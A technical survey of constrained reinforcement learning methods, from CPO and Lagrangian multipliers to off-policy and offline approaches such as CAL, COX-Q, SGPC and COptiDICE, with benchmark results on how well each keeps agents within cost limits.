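PID control has not improved results in every study. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to a goal, the PID version had a lower mean cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

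### Constrained policy optimisation, step by step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an extension of TRPO that tries to keep every policy during training near the cost limit. CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update instead of carrying one over from the last.

The starting point is an exact formula for the cost of a candidate policy π′ in terms of the current policy π:

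J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the expectation runs over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes. The learner cannot evaluate this before trying π′, because it does not know which states π′ will visit. CPO uses the states in the current batch instead, which come from π. For a small change in policy, the error is small compared with the change itself. CPO approximates the reward in the same way.

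Because the approximation is only good nearby, CPO restricts the search to a trust region, as TRPO does. It allows only policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved, is at most a small number δ. Each update therefore aims to solve:

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

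For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even this is expensive. CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear functions of the parameter change Δθ and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to e + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, e is the current excess J_c(π) − d, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. With one cost limit, this problem has a closed-form solution. A line search then shortens the step until batch estimates satisfy the cost and KL constraints in the form they had before this last simplification.

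Sometimes no step can do that. The largest cost reduction available inside the trust region, in the linear approximation, is √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). If the current excess is larger, CPO takes a recovery step:

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

This step moves the policy to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward. A line search follows this step too.

In the two-route example, the cost is linear in p, so the approximation is exact. CPO can raise p to a quarter and stop there, since a higher p would break the constraint.

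### What the CPO guarantee covers

Achiam and colleagues derive a version of the update that never breaks the limit if the starting policy meets it. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and the penalty is so steep when γ is close to 1 that the steps become too small to be practical. CPO replaces the penalty with the trust region. For an update that solves the trust-region problem exactly, the worst case is

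J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

This bound is loose at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so if ε is 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. But when each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes the same dependence on γ in its extension of CPO, and adds that neither analysis accounts for errors in estimating costs and advantages from samples. The bound also does not cover recovery steps, because it assumes a solution to the update problem, and recovery steps are taken when there is none.

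In the 2017 experiments, CPO did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues tested a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the other, which only the point robot and the ant attempted, the robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO held costs close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline with the same trust-region steps often went over or stayed too far below. In the circle task, for example, the baseline kept the ant roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and costs rose faster than the multiplier could.

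A fixed penalty was worse. In the same ant task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never earned any reward.

In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues built in a safety margin by adding to CPO's cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Without this estimate, CPO came close to the limit but did not fully keep to it.

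### What the later methods change

| Method | Base algorithm | How it handles the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO, TRPO | Multiplier that adds up past violations |
| PID-Lagrangian | PPO | Multiplier that also uses the current excess and its growth |
| RCPO | Actor-critic | Penalty inside the reward, with a single critic |
| CPO | TRPO | New multiplier at each update, plus a recovery step |
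| PCPO | TRPO | Reward step, then projection back to the limit |
| FOCOPS | TRPO's trust region, with simpler gradient steps | Solves for ideal action probabilities, then fits the network to them |
| CUP | PPO | Reward step, then projection with a multiplier |
| IPO | PPO | Logarithmic barrier just inside the limit |
| P3O | PPO | Penalty on the excess only |
| CRPO | Natural policy gradient, or TRPO | Reward step within the limit, cost step above it |

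PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP all use some form of projection. PCPO first improves the reward as TRPO would, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate cost constraint. FOCOPS and CUP avoid the computationally demanding matrix calculations of CPO and PCPO. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue in *CSPO* that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the cost limit and can lead away from the best policy within it.

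IPO adds a barrier term such as (1/t) log(d − J_c) to the objective, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. In the two-route example with t = 10, the best share of short trips is 0.225 instead of 0.25, and the cart earns 6.9 instead of 7. A larger t reduces this gap but makes the barrier steeper. Stooke and colleagues note that IPO also generally needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, since the logarithm is undefined beyond it. A randomly initialised policy may not meet the limit.

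P3O subtracts a penalty of κ·max(0, J_c − d), which is zero when cost is within the limit. For the cart, the one-quarter mixture is then the unique best policy whenever κ is above 20. Taking more short trips adds reward without penalty until they make up a quarter of the mixture, after which the penalty outweighs the added reward. However, the designer does not know this threshold for κ in advance, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that a very large κ amplifies errors in the gradient estimates.

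CRPO, which Tengyu Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a step to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step to reduce cost otherwise. It uses no multiplier. Xu and colleagues prove that it converges to the constrained optimum for finite problems, but individual policies can still exceed the limit during training.

### Why these methods need fresh data

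The limit applies to J_c(π), the expected cost of the current policy. The average cost of a batch is an unbiased estimate of J_c(π) only if the current policy collected the batch. Suppose the cart now always takes the long route, but half the trips in the dataset come from an earlier policy that always took the short one. The average failure rate in the data is 0.1, twice the limit, so λ would keep rising even though the current policy never fails.

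CPO also needs fresh data because its approximations average over the states that the current policy visits. Achiam and colleagues chose these approximations partly to avoid estimating a candidate policy's cost from another policy's data, which is hard to do. PPO reuses a batch for several gradient steps but corrects for the changed action probabilities.

Even a fresh batch gives only a rough estimate of the policy's average cost per episode. With 30 episodes per batch and a standard deviation of 30 in episode cost, the average has a standard error of about 5.5. If the limit is 25, the learner will often misjudge whether the policy exceeds it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes PPO-Lagrangian as updating its policy more stably than the off-policy SAC version but needing more samples.

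Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that model-free methods without a replay buffer have to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them.

### The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

Ray and colleagues wrote that paper to accompany OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). The suite has three robots (a point, a car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box). Each combination has two constrained difficulty levels, making 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path. Each step with an unsafe contact or in a hazardous area has a cost of 1.

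Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the average excess over the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

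| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment. On Doggo, its violation score was 1.07, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit in nearly every environment, but often by earning very little reward. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05.

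This reversed the 2017 result, and Achiam, who led the CPO paper, helped report it. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. Their test also differed slightly from the 2017 one because they left out the learned failure estimate that had given CPO a margin. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and caution that the scores may not reflect the best performance of any of them.

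### Results from 2025 and 2026

Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve on-policy methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with five seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. The table shows return followed by cost for four of the methods on seven of the tasks, averaged over the last 100 rounds of training after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

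| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,417 / 26.4 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| Car, button | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 | −1.4 / 32.7 |
| Car, goal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 6.2 / 24.6 |
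| Point, button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 1.4 / 24.0 |
| Point, goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 6.4 / 25.1 |

CPO looks much better here than in 2019. It stayed within the limit on Ant and Humanoid, matched it on one task and exceeded it by 2 to 8 on the other four. Both the tasks and the code are different, so the two comparisons don't show which change helped. PID-Lagrangian did well on the locomotion tasks, but its returns on the four navigation tasks were far below those of PPO-Lagrangian. This fits with *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that PID settings rarely carry over from one task to another.

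Belouadah and colleagues' CSPO extends PPO-Lagrangian. While the policy exceeds the cost limit, CSPO adds a term to the multiplier that grows with the excess and shrinks where cost is very sensitive to the policy's parameters. This acts like a proportional term that switches off below the limit. Of the four methods, only CSPO stayed under the limit on every task in the table, and it also did so on the other two tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS got a reward of 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO got only 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues also chose one CSPO setting separately for locomotion and navigation.

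Belouadah and colleagues also found that, during training on the point robot's goal task, CSPO took about 3 rounds to return to the limit after a violation, compared with 7 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21 for FOCOPS. CSPO still averaged 66 violations per run, and on the button task it had more than PPO-Lagrangian (104 against 83). Belouadah and colleagues prove only that a sufficiently small update reduces the excess when the excess is above a certain threshold, so repeated small violations remain possible.

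Zhang and colleagues modify the multiplier differently, by estimating how the cost would drift on its own as the policy changes and offsetting that drift. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 89% smaller ones. Part of the improvement in stability comes from a temporary target that starts at the initial policy's cost and moves smoothly to the real limit. An unsafe initial policy is therefore allowed to break the limit early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that can hurt someone.

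C-TRPO, a 2025 method by Milosevic and colleagues, reshapes TRPO's trust region so that it contains only safe policies. If the learner had exact costs, no update could cross the limit. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO had to estimate costs from samples and finished above the limit on three of the nine tasks, with an average cost of 34.8 on the car's button task.

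## What changes when a cost limit is learned from replayed data?

An off-policy method can learn from each step of experience many times. In the navigation experiments in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), the agent adds one transition to the replay buffer at each step and then trains on 256 transitions drawn at random. It therefore uses each transition about 256 times on average, compared with a few times for PPO. Benchmarks often train off-policy methods for 1 to 3 million steps and on-policy methods for 10 million.

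Learning from replayed data can reduce the total harm done during training if it lets the agent learn in fewer environment steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, an on-policy agent that trains for 10 million steps and stays exactly at a cost limit of 25 per episode incurs a total cost of 250,000. An off-policy agent that needs only 1 million steps could average 250 per episode, ten times the limit, and incur the same total.

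Replay makes the current policy's cost harder to estimate, and it allows the agent to collect data with a policy other than the one the cost limit applies to.

### SAC-Lagrangian

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier to SAC. It trains the cost critic Q_c(s, a) towards the target

c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where the cost c and next state s′ come from a stored transition and a′ is a new sample from the current policy. The stored cost and next state depend only on the state and the action taken there, so they remain valid whichever policy chose that action. This is how old data can inform an estimate of a new policy's cost.

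SAC-Lagrangian updates the policy to maximise Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a), plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness, over states from the replay buffer. Q_r is the lower of two reward critics' estimates, and Q_c is the cost critic's estimate. In the version that *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes, λ rises when the average of Q_c over those states exceeds the limit. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ using the measured cost of a fresh batch, whereas SAC-Lagrangian uses the cost critic's predictions, averaged over states that earlier policies visited. An error in the cost critic therefore distorts both the policy and λ.

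The limit also needs converting, because the critic predicts discounted cost while benchmarks limit the undiscounted cost of an episode. For an episode of T steps, Li and colleagues use

d_Q = d(1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)).

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the critic's limit is about 2.5. The conversion is exact if the expected cost is the same at every step.

### Why cost critics underestimate

Suppose the cart can drive through any of several gaps between shelves, and each gap has a true failure probability of 0.2. The critic's estimate for each gap is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability and independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the gap with the lowest estimate.

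| Number of gaps | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.100 |

If the limit is 0.15, every gap's true cost exceeds it. But with ten gaps, the chosen one looks safe unless all ten estimates are too high, which happens in 1 of 1,024 cases. A robot with continuous actions has even more actions to choose from, although similar actions tend to have similar estimation errors.

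*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument, which goes back to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz, to cost critics. Whenever λ is above zero, the policy update favours actions with low estimated costs, including those whose estimates are too low. The error then spreads, because the estimate for one state is part of the target for the state before it. If this selection lowers every next-state estimate by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bias builds up to about −1, which is large compared with a limit of 2.5. The agent can correct the error by trying the action and recording its cost, but only after the harm has occurred.

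Reward critics overestimate, which does less damage than underestimating cost. If every reward estimate is 5 points too high, the best action is still the best. Cost estimates are compared with a fixed limit, so underestimating every action's cost by the same amount can make a violation appear to be within the limit.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian's cost estimates on two tasks by comparing the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 new episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies satisfied the cost limit poorly.

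### The same bias in on-policy training

Cost critics can also underestimate costs without replay. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost critics' estimates in CPO and PID-Lagrangian with averages over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in several environments. They attribute this to the same selection of low estimates, but they derive the effect for Q-learning and for a type of policy update that CPO does not use, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation. The bias may do less damage in on-policy methods because they check measured costs against the limit and use the critic mainly to decide which actions to make more likely.

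Their method, MICE, raises the cost estimate near places where the agent has recently incurred costs. It stores those states in a memory, after compressing each one with a random projection. For a new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost:

c_I = √(Σ K), with K = ξ/(ℓ² + ξ) and ξ = 0.001,

where ℓ is the distance to a stored state. K is 1 for an identical state and has already fallen to 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′). The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured on recent trajectories and falls when it is above. A discount also shrinks β over time, so that the estimate can settle at the ordinary cost.

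Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and PID-Lagrangian and trained on eight simulated tasks for 10 million steps each, with a cost limit of 25. MICE broke the limit less often than PID-Lagrangian and CUP, with similar or better returns. Replacing the extra cost that MICE adds with a constant lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. This suggests that where the extra cost applies matters as well as its size. Their worst-case bound on violations is lower than CPO's by the expected total of the extra cost, but it keeps the term that makes CPO's bound so loose.

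### WCSAC, CVPO and CAL

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the expected cost in SAC-Lagrangian with CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. This stricter standard leaves a margin that can offset some underestimation of cost. However, CVaR addresses variation between episodes rather than errors in the critic, which can misestimate the cost of the worst episodes as well as the average.

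Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), a 2022 method by Zuxin Liu and colleagues, alternates between two steps in the manner of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. The first step calculates improved action probabilities in proportion to

π(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/τ).

CVPO's first step chooses λ and τ by convex optimisation so that the resulting action probabilities meet the cost limit and stay close to the old policy. The second step fits the policy network to these probabilities. In the two-route example, the first step can give the short route a probability of exactly one quarter. The calculation still relies on a cost critic trained on replayed data, so if the critic underestimates cost, CVPO will also choose the wrong λ.

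Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), the method of Wu and colleagues, targets the critic's error directly. It trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and uses

mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose two critics both estimate a failure probability of 0.14 for one gap, but estimate 0.04 and 0.24 for another, so the mean is 0.14 for each gap. With k = 0.5, the second gap's estimate rises to 0.19, above a limit of 0.15, and the first gap's stays at 0.14. The agent therefore avoids actions the critics disagree about, which are usually those with little data. Comparing the critics cannot reveal an error they all share. On a button-pressing task where costs were rare, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

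CAL also replaces λ in the policy update with max(0, λ + w(Q̂_c − d)), where Q̂_c is the raised estimate and w is a fixed weight. The added term damps the cost's swings around the limit, like the proportional term in a PID controller. As the policy settles, new data concentrate on the states it visits and the critics' estimates move closer together, so the margin added to the cost estimate gradually disappears.

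Both parts were necessary in the experiments. Without the raised estimate (k = 0), violations increased and the final policy exceeded the cost limit on two navigation tasks. Performance oscillated severely without the added term (w = 0). The full method reached rewards and costs comparable to leading on-policy methods while using far fewer samples.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The platform updated its bidding policy only between weeks, which places the training partway between ordinary replay and learning from a fixed dataset. The aim was to maximise advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. In the fourth week, payments were 226 (in rescaled units) with CAL and 96 with CUP, the best of the other methods. CAL also had the lowest violation rate, but by a much smaller margin (17.3%, against 19.5%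 for CUP).

### Exploration that ignores the limit

An on-policy agent collects data with the same policy whose cost it limits. An off-policy agent can add random noise to its actions or deliberately favour unfamiliar ones during training, then stop doing both for testing. Its cost can therefore be within the limit in testing but well above it during data collection. Similarly, Q-learning's path along the cliff edge was safe only for an agent that had stopped making random moves.

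Optimistic actor-critic, which Kamil Ciosek and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a common source of such a push. It trains several reward critics and forms an optimistic estimate that is higher where they disagree. During data collection, it shifts the policy's average action in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, without using cost in the calculation. A cap δ on the KL divergence from the original policy sets the size of the shift, which is √(2δ) standard deviations for a one-dimensional action.

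ORAC, the 2025 method by James McCarthy and colleagues, explores towards actions with a high upper estimate of reward and a low lower estimate of cost. It combines this with WCSAC's tail estimate and CAL's augmented Lagrangian. The optimism counteracts cautious critics, which can keep an agent away from safe actions. But the lower estimate of cost is lowest where the critics' estimates differ most, so ORAC can favour unfamiliar, dangerous actions. According to Li and colleagues, McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not enforce the cost limit during data collection.

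### How COX-Q limits exploration

Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q), by Li and colleagues, extends SAC and keeps CAL's augmented Lagrangian. Before each exploratory action, it chooses the direction of the shift and then its length.

If the estimated cost is within the limit, COX-Q follows g_r, the gradient of the optimistic reward estimate. (The paper's pseudocode also subtracts a cost term here, although the main text does not.) If the estimated cost is above the limit, COX-Q starts from g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the gradient of the lower cost estimate. If moving in that direction would reduce the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost, COX-Q takes the closest direction that does neither.

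For example, suppose a car's action consists of acceleration and steering, with equal variance in both, and that g_r = (4, 1), g_c = (1, 0) and λ = 1. The starting direction is (3, 1), which raises the cost because it includes more acceleration. Removing the part along g_c leaves (0, 1), so the car explores by steering. To a first approximation, this raises the reward estimate and leaves the cost estimate unchanged. The rule therefore prevents exploration from raising the estimated cost further, but does not always lower it.

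The length depends on the remaining cost, r = d − Q_c, and on how fast the average cost estimate rises along the chosen direction, s:

- if s is negative, COX-Q takes the full step
- if s is positive and r is not negative, it takes the full step or r/s, whichever is shorter
- if s is positive and r is negative, it does not shift the action at all

If 0.4 of the cost allowance is left and the estimated cost rises by 0.2 per unit of step size, the step can be at most 2 units, even if the cap on KL divergence would allow 6.

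COX-Q also adjusts that cap using the average cost of recent data, so that it explores less when recent costs are above the limit. The printed formula instead raises the cap when costs are too high. This must be a misprint, because Li and colleagues turned the adjustment off in their driving tests to keep exploration from shrinking to zero while costs were above the limit.

These calculations depend on accurate cost estimates, so COX-Q also changes the critics. Each truncated quantile critic predicts a range of possible totals instead of a single average. COX-Q pools the predictions of all its critics, sorts them, and drops the highest for reward and the lowest for cost. If the pooled cost predictions are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their average is 2, and dropping the two zeros raises it to 2.67. This offsets underestimation of the cost, and the number of values dropped determines the size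 of the correction.

### COX-Q on Safe Velocity, Safe Navigation and SMARTS

In Safe Velocity, four simulated robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. Li and colleagues trained every method with ten random seeds. They give the cost limit per episode as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods and quickly brought test costs close to zero, while its data-collection costs stayed near or below the limit. Every other off-policy method had higher data-collection costs on at least one robot. The humanoid is a weak test of safety because no competing method made it walk fast enough to reach the threshold.

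Li and colleagues removed parts of COX-Q and found that the quantile critics accounted for most of the gain in reward. Optimistic exploration raised costs during data collection on Safe Velocity, but the constraint on direction and length kept the increase within the limit.

The results differed on Safe Navigation. On five tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q matched or exceeded the returns of the other off-policy methods. Its advantage was clearest on two car tasks with buttons and one in which a robot pushes an object. Its training and test costs exceeded the limit early in training, when the critics underestimated cost, but both ended below it. The constrained exploration made little difference because reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle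 than exploration. Dropping quantiles suppressed learning on these tasks, so they used a tail estimate like WCSAC's instead.

SMARTS is a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent. The table shows collisions in 2,000 test episodes and then unsafe events during 512,000 training steps. The ORAC version here uses COX-Q's quantile critics.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
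|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 331 / 3,697 | 183 / 4,969 | 195 / 5,513 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 / 1,570 | 33 / 1,755 | 55 / 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 / 1,544 | 23 / 739 | 36 / 1,675 |
| ORAC | 97 / 3,215 | 18 / 3,589 | 28 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 1,665 | 12 / 1,123 | 21 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many unsafe training events as ORAC in two scenarios and less than a third as many at the intersection. ORAC's low collision count in overtaking overstates its performance, because 887 of its 2,000 test episodes ran out of time, compared with none for COX-Q. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios, but more test collisions than COX-Q. The choice between CAL and COX-Q depends on whether crashes during training are real or simulated. Each method had only one training run, so small differences such as 12 collisions against 18 may be chance.

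None of the methods met the limit of 0.01 average cost per episode. Each collision or drive off the road adds 10 to the cost. COX-Q had 14 such events at the intersection, for an average cost of 0.07, and 103 while overtaking, for an average of about 0.5. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a nearly impossible limit so that reward and cost would conflict often. They also note that other vehicles in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid.

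### On-policy and off-policy methods in OmniSafe

Li and colleagues cite the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods struggle with cost limits. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library with thirteen on-policy algorithms for standard cost limits and only three off-policy ones. The library's documentation now covers six off-policy versions, which combine SAC, TD3 or DDPG (a predecessor of TD3) with an ordinary or a PID multiplier.

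The table combines results from OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* for the eight tasks they share. Each cell gives reward followed by cost, and the cost limit is 25. The on-policy methods trained for 10 million steps. The off-policy methods trained for 3 million steps on Humanoid and the two goal tasks, and 1 million on the rest.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
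|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,897 / 5.7 | 1,944 / 63.3 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,042 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,741 / 10.5 | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,885 / 9.0 |
| Hopper | 963 / 20.2 | 929 / 40.7 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,392 / 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,940 / 17.6 | 5,752 / 10.7 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 6,551 / 59.6 |
| Swimmer | 11 / 22.7 | 16 / 13.3 | 65 / 28.0 | 81 / 22.2 |
| Walker | 2,676 / 30.7 | 2,996 / 22.5 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 3,207 / 15.0 |
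| Car, goal | 10.8 / 22.7 | 7.3 / 33.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 27.0 / 26.8 |
| Point, goal | 21.5 / 19.2 | 25.3 / 28.0 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 |

The average cost exceeded the limit in 17 of 48 results for the six off-policy versions and in 8 of 40 for the five on-policy methods that use a multiplier (the two in the table, their PID versions and RCPO). That supports the claim, but the pattern holds only on the six locomotion tasks, where the off-policy methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 36 results and the on-policy methods in 2 of 30. On the two goal tasks, the on-policy methods exceeded it more often, in 6 of 10 results compared with 3 of 12 for the off-policy methods.

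Training length may explain part of this. The off-policy methods exceeded the limit in 14 of the 30 results from 1 million steps, but in only 3 of the 18 from 3 million. The longer runs were also on different tasks, which could also account for the difference. Still, the pattern fits OmniSafe's explanation for the longer runs on the goal tasks, that off-policy methods need more steps there to estimate value accurately. Many of the averages also have large standard deviations. SAC with a PID multiplier, for example, had an average cost of 92 on Hopper with a standard deviation of 78.

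### Do off-policy methods still break their limits?

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared both regimes at equal numbers of training steps. They used eight tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, and trained for 1 million steps on four tasks and 3 million on the other four. The rewards below are for the point robot.

| Method | Regime | Tasks over the limit | Reward, goal | Reward, button |
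|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | On-policy | 6 of 8 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| CUP | On-policy | 2 of 8 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 4 of 8 | 20.6 | 32.6 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 3 of 8 | 23.5 | 34.7 |
| CVPO | Off-policy | 1 of 8 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| SAC-SGPC | Off-policy | 0 of 8 | 25.6 | 29.4 |
| TD3-SGPC | Off-policy | 0 of 8 | 23.3 | 33.8 |

With the same amount of data, the off-policy methods got at least twice as much reward as the on-policy methods on these two tasks, and most of them exceeded the cost limit on as many tasks or fewer. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. In OmniSafe's longer runs, CPO reached a reward of 20.5 on the same goal task, with a cost of 28.8.

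SGPC, the method Liu and colleagues propose, changes how the policy is trained but does not alter the actions it chooses. When the critic predicts too much cost, SGPC tries small random changes to the policy's action, picks one with a lower predicted excess and trains the policy towards it. It also corrects some of the critic's underestimation by subtracting the gap between the critic's average prediction and the cost measured in recent episodes. The resulting policies often stayed well below the cost limit. On the car's goal task, SAC-SGPC earned a reward of 31.8 at a cost of 13.0, while SAC-Lagrangian earned 34.8 at a cost of 25.9.

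The methods differed more under stricter limits. On four tasks with a cost limit of 5, both versions of SGPC stayed within the limit throughout. TD3-Lagrangian reached a cost of 390 on Hopper, and SAC-Lagrangian reached 33.

Off-policy methods still satisfy constraints poorly when they use a plain multiplier with a plain cost critic, especially after short training or under a strict limit. Methods that correct the critic now produce final policies that meet ordinary benchmark limits about as well as on-policy methods do, and they need far fewer steps. There is less evidence that they collect data safely. COX-Q kept collection costs near the limit when costs were frequent but exceeded it early in training when they were rare, and the results from SGPC and OmniSafe cover only the cost of trained policies.

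## Can an agent learn safely from recorded data or a learned model?

An agent can do much of its learning away from the real environment, either from a fixed dataset or inside a learned simulation.

### Why an offline policy can still be unsafe

Offline training cannot cause accidents, because the agent takes no actions while it trains, but the dataset may include past accidents. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of driving data that include high-speed collisions.

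The danger returns at deployment, when the policy may choose actions that the dataset never covered and for which the critic's estimates are only guesses. An online agent discovers wrong estimates by trying the actions during training, but an offline agent still has them when it is deployed. As with replayed data, errors in the cost estimates do the most damage.

One remedy is to add a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that this constraint can conflict with the cost limit. Suppose half of the cart's recorded trips took the short route, with its 20% failure rate, and half took the long one. A policy that matches the data fails on 10% of trips, twice the 5% limit. Training only on the long trips removes the failures, but the cart then earns 6 instead of the 7 it could earn by mixing the routes.

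Training only on the successful trips doesn't solve the problem either. Four in five short trips succeed, so short trips make up 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of the successful ones. A policy that imitates the successful trips still fails about 9% of the time.

### COptiDICE: reweighting the data

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, go back to the linear program over visit frequencies. Let x_D(s, a) be the frequency of a state and action in the dataset, x(s, a) their frequency under the new policy, and w(s, a) the ratio x/x_D. Apart from the cost limit and the usual conditions on transitions, the problem is:

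maximise Σ x_D(s, a) [w(s, a) r(s, a) − α f(w(s, a))].

The function f, for example ½(w − 1)², penalises weights far from 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the cart example, a weight of 0.5 on short trips and 1.5 on long ones turns the half-and-half dataset into the optimal mixture, in which one quarter of the trips are short. COptiDICE then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, counting each in proportion to its weight.

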